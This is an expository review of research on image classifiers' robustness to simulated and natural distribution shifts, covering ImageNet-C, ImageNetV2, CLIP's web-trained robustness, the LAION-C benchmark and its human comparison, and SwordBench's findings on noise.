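DeepAugment with AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy on distorted images by almost 17 points and its effective robustness by 0.7 points. The model's clean accuracy fell slightly, so the calculated gain on ImageNetV2 is only about 0.3 points. Many of the differences in the last column are too small to interpret individually, because each accuracy has a margin of error of about one point.

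Among the networks with some special training, the correlation between robustness to distortion and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. On ObjectNet the correlation was −0.01. Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to simulated shifts often transfers little or not at all to natural ones.

The video frames fit this conclusion less well. The correlations there were 0.61 and 0.52, and training on JPEG compression raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on one collection of YouTube frames by 6.3 points. Taori and colleagues do not settle on a reason. Perhaps video frames resemble the simulated images because they often contain compression damage and motion blur.

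The ImageNetV2 result is limited for the same reason. Most of its photographs are presumably as clear as the original ones, so a network that handles noise better would gain little on them. The result is good evidence that robustness is not a single ability that carries over to any new photograph, but it doesn't show that training against simulated blur fails to help with real blur.

Some single distortions predicted performance on ImageNetV2 much better than the average of all of them. With the images saved in ImageNet-C, the correlation was 0.56 for brightness and 0.55 for saturation, compared with 0.08 for Gaussian noise. But training on a distortion that predicts performance on new photographs does not necessarily improve that performance. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had only slightly better effective robustness than its ordinary counterpart (−0.28, against −0.36).

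Results on ImageNet-A differed from those on the other sets because its photographs were chosen for being misclassified by ResNet-50. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on clean images brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Much of the set's difficulty was evidently specific to ResNet-50. Special training made little difference to accuracy on ImageNet-A.

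### The exception for much more data

The networks that most clearly beat the line on new photographs without losing clean accuracy had trained on far more images, but their gains were small. EfficientNet-L2 trained on hundreds of times as many images as ImageNet provides and closed about an eighth of its predicted gap.

More training images did not always help, either. The ResNet-101 in the table was trained on the same 300 million Google images as EfficientNet-L2 but fell slightly below the line. The ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 categories did best with much less data. Taori and colleagues suggest that the diversity or quality of the labels may matter.

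They also trained networks on subsets of ImageNet, from half of it down to one thirty-second. These networks were less accurate but stayed on the same line. Cutting the number of categories from 1,000 to 500, 250 or 125 did not change effective robustness either. Simply adding more images of the same kind therefore does not seem to bring robustness, though it might with datasets larger than ImageNet. The study predates CLIP and similar networks trained on captioned web images.

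### Blurry photographs, paintings and French shops

In the paper that introduced DeepAugment, Hendrycks and colleagues disputed the idea that gains on simulated distortions don't carry over to real images. The most direct test used 1,000 photographs from Flickr, found by searching for ImageNet category names plus the word "blurry". According to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix had the lowest error.

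Some of those methods, such as using a larger network, also raise clean accuracy, which could explain their gains. Higher clean accuracy can't explain the result for DeepAugment with AugMix, which makes a ResNet-50 slightly less accurate on clean images. The set is small and covers only blur, so it provides no evidence about real noise or fog. Still, it's the best evidence here that a simulated distortion can stand in for its real counterpart.

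The second test was ImageNet-R, with 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet categories. A ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs in these categories and 63.9% of the renditions. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on renditions to 53.2%, with almost the same error on photographs (8.0%). Pretraining on ten times as many labelled images cut the error on renditions only to 62.8%.

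Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their own study and confirmed the gain. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix was 10.2 points above the line, although it was right on the line for ImageNetV2. The best network trained on extra data was 29.1 points above it, but its training images may have included renditions. So the two teams largely agree on the measurements but disagree about which natural shift should count as typical, and I don't think any single shift is typical.

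Hendrycks and colleagues' third test shows how much the answer depends on the type of shift. They trained networks to tell 20 types of business apart from pictures of shop fronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Whichever augmentation method they used, error rates roughly doubled on shop fronts in France. An older camera or an earlier year made much less difference. French shops have different architecture and signs, and training on images with altered textures doesn't teach a network those differences.

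### Choosing distortions that predict better

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, asked whether choosing distortions better would make a benchmark more predictive. Many benchmarks include several distortions that test nearly the same thing, such as three kinds of noise, and these can dominate the average score.

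To find such overlaps, they trained one network on each of 40 distortions and measured how much each helped with the others. Suppose an ordinary network keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under blur, a network trained on blur keeps 90%, and one trained on noise keeps 65%. Noise training then brings (65 − 40)/(90 − 40) = 50% of the benefit of blur training. If blur training brings 30% of the benefit of noise training, the overlap between the two is the average, 0.4. (Negative averages count as zero.)

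A clustering program then sorted the 40 distortions into six groups by their patterns of overlap. Five roughly correspond to spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine grain and colour, while the sixth is a mixture. The researchers drew 1,000 random benchmarks of each size and composition, and measured how strongly 21 networks' accuracy losses on each benchmark correlated with their losses on natural test sets. The table gives the average correlations.

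| Natural test set | 6 distortions from 2 groups | 6 distortions from 6 groups | 18 distortions from 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| ObjectNet | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Covering more groups and using more distortions each helped on every test set, but the improvements were modest. Two other benchmarks in the same comparison did better on ImageNetV2 (0.86 and 0.92), though much worse on ImageNet-R (0.57 and 0.44).

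These correlations aren't directly comparable with the much lower 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, because Laugros and colleagues correlated raw losses of accuracy, without first subtracting what clean accuracy predicts. They say that the networks they compare have similar clean accuracy, but the set runs from a ResNet-18 to a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on Instagram images, and Taori and colleagues measured about 70% and 84% for networks of these types. More accurate networks tend to lose less on both kinds of test, which probably explains part of the correlation.

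### Where the line breaks down

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely clean accuracy predicts accuracy after a shift. They found strong correlations between the two for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife camera photographs and an object pose estimation task. The correlations held across architectures, amounts of training data and training durations.

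The linear trend was weaker for some of the simulated distortions in CIFAR-10-C and for Camelyon17, a medical task in which networks look for tumours in tissue samples from a hospital absent from their training data. In the researchers' theoretical model, which uses normally distributed data, the trend can break down when a shift changes how strongly features vary and how they vary together. Noise is plausibly such a shift, because it adds variation in fine detail, and two networks with equal clean accuracy can differ greatly in how much they rely on fine detail.

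Clean accuracy largely predicts how ordinary networks rank on ImageNetV2, but not how they rank under noise. Distortion benchmarks are therefore needed to measure performance under noise directly.

A correlation between averages can also hide failures within a test set. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes research in which some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although the average at the second hospital looked good.

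Accuracy can also fall sharply, whether or not the models' ranking changes. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray (2026), in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis*, an opinion article in *PLOS Biology*, cite a network trained on over 3 million wildlife-camera images from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on images like its training images, but as little as 36% accurate on other collections from the same region. The animal's distance and angle, the background and the other species present vary from site to site, and no test set covers every combination.

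The article concludes that most, if not all, current measures of whether a model will transfer are "severely misleading" outside tightly limited uses. This conclusion is too strong for measures used to choose between models, because rankings held up well on ImageNetV2 and Miller and colleagues also found a strong correlation for wildlife cameras. It is much more convincing for accuracy figures used to predict how a model will perform elsewhere.

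### What a distortion benchmark can stand in for

ImageNet-C seems to be a reasonable substitute for real photographs with the same kinds of distortion, at least for blur. It can't replace photographs of unfamiliar places or objects, because none of its 15 distortions resembles a change of country or viewpoint.

The average score may be the wrong number to use even for a single camera. In Taori and colleagues' tests on neighbouring video frames, networks that coped well with Gaussian noise tended to score above the line (a correlation of 0.71 on one collection), while those that coped well with fog tended to fall below it (−0.64). This looks like the same trade-off between noise and fog. Adversarially trained networks, which usually do badly in fog, were on average 6.7 points above the line on that collection. But adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's actual accuracy there by an average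 of 8.5 points, so steadier answers between frames were a poor reason to use it.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray recommend that users test models on their own labelled images, for instance through online previews that run a model without installing it. With a thousand photographs, users can estimate accuracy to within about 3 percentage points. That is enough to detect a fall from 97% to 36%, but not to tell whether a new training method has improved accuracy in rain by half a percentage point.

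## Models trained on web images: the LAION-C test

Taori and colleagues finished their study before OpenAI released CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP and its successors do far better than earlier networks on most of the older robustness tests. This may be because they handle unfamiliar images better, or because their training data included images similar to those in the tests.

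### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has an image network and a text network, and each produces an embedding. At every training step, the program takes a batch of images with their captions and computes a similarity score sᵢⱼ between each image i and each caption j. The loss for image i is

−log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ),

where sᵢᵢ is the score for the image's own caption and τ is a scaling factor. (Each caption has a matching term that compares it with all the images.) If the scaled scores for three captions are 3, 1 and 0, and the right caption has the 3, the loss is 0.17. If all three scores are equal, it is 1.10. Training therefore pulls an image towards its own caption and away from the others, which is why researchers call this a contrastive loss.

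CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a cat", so it needs no ImageNet labels. Researchers call its accuracy in this setting zero-shot accuracy. On ImageNetV2, OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6 percentage points of accuracy, half as much as most ordinary networks.

### Captions or a wider range of images?

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five possible causes of this robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the captions, the written category descriptions used at test time, and the contrastive loss.

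To separate the effect of captions from that of the training images, researchers traced 463,622 labeled ImageNet training images back to Flickr and recovered their original titles, descriptions and tags. For 94% of the images, this text contained the name of the correct category. The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 on the captions using CLIP's method, and the same image network on ordinary labels. The caption-trained networks showed roughly the same relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift as ordinary ImageNet networks, so captions gave them little or no effective robustness.

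In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues labelled 15 million captioned Flickr photographs by searching the captions for category names. A classifier trained on these labels, without a language model, performed about as well as a CLIP-style model trained on the same photographs. They conclude that the more diverse images are the main cause. Captions help indirectly, because they let researchers train on images that nobody has sorted into categories.

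The evidence on captions comes from weak models. The best caption-trained network classified only 31.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly, about half as many as OpenAI's smaller CLIP models. Captions might matter more at a larger scale. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still called the cause of CLIP's robustness an open question. The experiments also tested only natural shifts, such as sketches and unusual viewpoints, and deliberately left out noise and blur.

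### Removing the closest matches

Diverse images could help by teaching a network more general features or by including near copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, looked for such copies in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They measured the similarity of two images by comparing their CLIP embeddings.

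LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. ImageNet's training set contained near duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION classified 35% of the sketches correctly when they had no close match, and up to 69% when they had an almost exact one.

Sketches with no close match in the training data may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, so the researchers retrained CLIP to test whether close matches themselves raise accuracy. For each test image, they removed every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet training image, so the remaining web images were no closer to the test set than ImageNet is. The table gives zero-shot accuracy.

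| Training images | Number removed (millions) | ImageNet (%) | Sketches (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 million, including ImageNet | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Without those closest to the sketches | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Without those closest to ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Without those closest to any of six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

An ordinary network with the same ImageNet accuracy would classify about 14% of the sketches correctly, about 36 points below CLIP. Removing the closest matches reduced CLIP's lead by 5.4 points, or 15%.

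But the training set still contained many sketches. If a test image showed a sketched dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and chairs, from which the network could learn what sketches look like. Mayilvahanan and colleagues considered removing all sketches but found no clear boundary, since a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug might count as one. The same problem is probably worse for distortions, though the study did not test noise or blur. Training a network on thousands of grainy photographs exposes it to grain, even if none of them shows a dalmatian.

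### Six artificial distortions

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) instead left the training data alone and designed distortions that should hardly ever occur on the web.

| Distortion | What the program does | Intensity 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, slightly tilted strokes | 224 to 60 columns of strokes |
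| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart | 4 to 20 regions |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate cells of a 14 × 14 grid | By 50 to as much as 255 brightness levels |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small pieces of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 pieces |

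(The paper describes the mosaic as an n × n grid with n rising from 4 to 28. A finer grid would make the picture easier to recognise, yet accuracy falls as n rises, so n is presumably the width of a tile.)

The test images come from ImageNet's validation set and are sorted into 16 everyday categories such as bird, boat, chair and tool. There are 273 photographs per category, six distortions and five intensities, for a total of 131,040 images. The researchers set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than chance (6.25%).

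### How unfamiliar are they?

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web images than ImageNet-C is. They searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's distortions and easily found similar pictures. They also showed that models do much worse on LAION-C. Finally, they measured the distance between collections of images with a statistic called FID:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

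μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two collections, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary together, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a single feature, means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 give 3² + (1 − 2)² = 10. Using features from a CLIP-trained network, the researchers measured a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

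The FID distances are weaker evidence than they look. There is no figure for undistorted photographs in the same 16 categories, so the choice of photographs may account for some of the distance of 70. FID also compares whole collections of images, but a network can learn from a small part of a collection. If LAION-400M contained 100,000 photographic mosaics, they would make up 0.025% of it and hardly affect its average. Glitched pictures do exist outside the benchmark, because the researchers based theirs on a public program for making them.

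A model may also score poorly on a familiar distortion if the distortion destroys information in the image. To check for this, the researchers took a large vision transformer that had been trained on two billion LAION images and then on ImageNet, and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet images with the LAION-C distortions.

| Distortion | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | After, at the highest intensity (%) |
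|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 47.7 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 92.5 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 73.7 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 14.3 |

Most of the images evidently still contained enough information to identify the category. The exceptions were images with the strongest stickers, which hide about 92% of the object. Even the specially trained network did little better than chance on these.

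This is also the best evidence that the distortions were unfamiliar. The distorted images contained useful information that the network had not learned to use from two billion web images. The gains for shapes and stickers are uncertain, however, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. Its breakdown by intensity implies that accuracy before the extra training was about 12% for shapes and 45% for stickers.

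### People overtaken, on some distortions

For the human comparison, 19 students completed 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. Each image stayed on screen for 2.5 seconds, far longer than the 200 milliseconds in the 2018 comparison, and the student then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, with 300 images of each, after practising on different ones.

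The researchers tested 58 vision models, together with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which accept both text and images. The table shows some of the results. The row for the best person combines the highest student score on each distortion.

| Observer | Luminance (%) | Shapes (%) | Stickers (%) | Mosaic (%) | Vertical lines (%) | Glitched (%) | All six (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA (giant) | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
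| EVA-02 (large) | 93.6 | 76.4 | 40.6 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| ViT-L, from OpenAI's CLIP | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 52.6 | 49.8 | 68.2 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 18.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 45.4 | 65.1 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 34.9 | 37.0 | 46.2 | 50.2 |
| Best person | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 58.0 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 55.2 |
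| Average person | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 71.0 | 47.0 |

Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift, from people outperforming models to models outperforming people. That is clearly right for three of the distortions, where the best models lead the best person by 35 points (luminance checkerboard), 41 points (shapes) and 18 points (stickers). On mosaics, vertical lines and glitched images, the best model and the best person are within 5 points. These are roughly ties, because each student saw only 300 images, which gives each human score a margin of error of up to about 6 points. At the highest intensity of vertical lines, people still beat every model.

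The size of the overall lead therefore depends on which distortions the benchmark includes, and its designers chose some to challenge human perception. A test made up only of mosaics, lines and glitches would have produced a draw. Even a draw would be a big change from 2018, when people were far ahead under most distortions. The ResNet-50 still scores well below the average person, so the improvement comes from newer models, not an easier test.

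Training on web images may not explain high scores on LAION-C. A medium-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger labelled version of ImageNet, scored 47.1%. Two models of similar size that were first trained on two billion LAION images scored 36.4% and 42.3%. The three models also differ in other ways, including patch size and architecture, but the result doesn't suggest that web data is necessary.

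The two EVA models learned by filling in hidden patches of images, which might explain why they handle stickers so well. BEiT v2, which also trained on hidden patches, reached 43.8% on stickers, well above every CLIP-trained model in the comparison. But it scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes, so training on hidden patches doesn't solve the problem of covered objects in general. The EVA models trained on only 30 to 38 million images, but they learned to reproduce the features of a CLIP network, so they benefited indirectly from the web images that network was trained on.

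### Different mistakes

To compare mistakes, the researchers used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 60% of the time would agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of images by chance. If they agree on 70%, κ is 0.18/0.48 ≈ 0.38.

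Between people and models, κ never rose much above 0.4, about the same as in earlier studies with older models. The newer models were more accurate, but their mistakes were no more like people's. However, only one person viewed each distorted image, so the study can't measure how often people agree with one another on LAION-C. If people also disagree a lot, the low values would be weaker evidence of a difference between people and models.

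One likely difference is the use of the background. At high intensities, the stickers hide almost all of the object, yet some vision transformers still classify the image correctly. Patches of sea between the stickers suggest "fish" or "boat", and with only 16 categories, such a guess is often right. The further training could have taught the network to use the same clues, so its success shows that the distorted images still contain information about the label, but that information may come from the background rather than the object.

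Counteranimal, a dataset in *SwordBench*, also provides evidence that CLIP uses backgrounds. It contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in typical and unusual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. Its creators found that CLIP was significantly less accurate on the photographs with unusual surroundings. A similar test of LAION-C would put the objects in front of unrelated backgrounds before adding the stickers.

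GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro seem to have made nearly the opposite mistake. When they misclassified images with stickers, they usually named something shown on the stickers and ignored the background. GPT-4o also labelled a mosaic of a fruit as "butterfly" because many of the small pictures in it showed butterflies. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform. VLM-RobustBench covers newer models, but its scores can't be used to update these results because it uses different distortions and tasks.

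### What the test can replace

The 16 broad categories make the human comparison possible but also make the task much easier than ImageNet's. On clean images, the vision transformer used for the further training scored 99.8%. A model that can tell a dog from a boat under heavy distortion may still be unable to tell dog breeds apart, which is the harder part of ImageNet.

LAION-C also does not replace a test of rain or sensor noise. Its stickers are somewhat like mud on a lens, and its checkerboard is somewhat like patchy shade, but no camera produces a mosaic of unrelated photographs. The benchmark is meant to represent distortions that nobody anticipated, and Li and colleagues do not compare its scores with accuracy on photographs taken in bad conditions. Someone choosing a model for a foggy road needs to know its accuracy in fog, regardless of whether it learned about fog from the web or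 generalised from something else. ImageNet-C comes closer to measuring that accuracy.

Models also rank more similarly on ImageNet-C and LAION-C than the talk of a paradigm shift suggests. For 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's τ) is 0.66, which means that, ignoring ties, about 83% of all pairs of models are in the same order on both.

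### Noise is still a problem for CLIP

Web-trained models can still fail on ordinary distortions of kinds they have seen in training. Mild grain is common in web photographs, but noise as strong as the worst in ImageNet-C is probably much rarer. Zeng and colleagues' vision-language model, for example, did very badly under Gaussian noise before adaptation.

*SwordBench* tested classifiers trained on the fixed features of CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on captioned images. Of the 19 distortions, only Gaussian noise and shot noise lowered accuracy consistently across these networks. The test was small, with 50 test photographs in each of ten categories. The categories were easy to tell apart, which should make a model look more robust than it is.

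The same benchmark examined what noise does to the features. If noise moved every image's features in one direction, removing that direction should undo the damage. For a feature vector h and a direction v of length 1, the correction is

h′ = h − (v · h) · v.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The researchers used 16 methods to find a direction that separates clean images from distorted ones. On SigLIP's features, most of these methods detected shot noise perfectly, but removing the direction recovered at most about 7% of the lost accuracy. For frosted glass blur, the best method recovered 19%. The network therefore clearly represents whether noise is present, but the noise also disturbs the features that identify the object. This fits the earlier finding that correcting means and variances repairs only part of the damage in a ResNet-50.

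Training on captions may also introduce a weakness. When the researchers printed the word "husky" faintly across photographs of cats, accuracy fell by 42% with CLIP's features and 16% with SigLIP's, but not at all with those of DINOv2, which learned without text. The classifiers had been trained on photographs marked with the correct category name, so they could learn to rely on the writing, much as Jacobsen and colleagues' network relied on a single pixel. DINOv2's classifier had the same training but apparently couldn't recognize the words.
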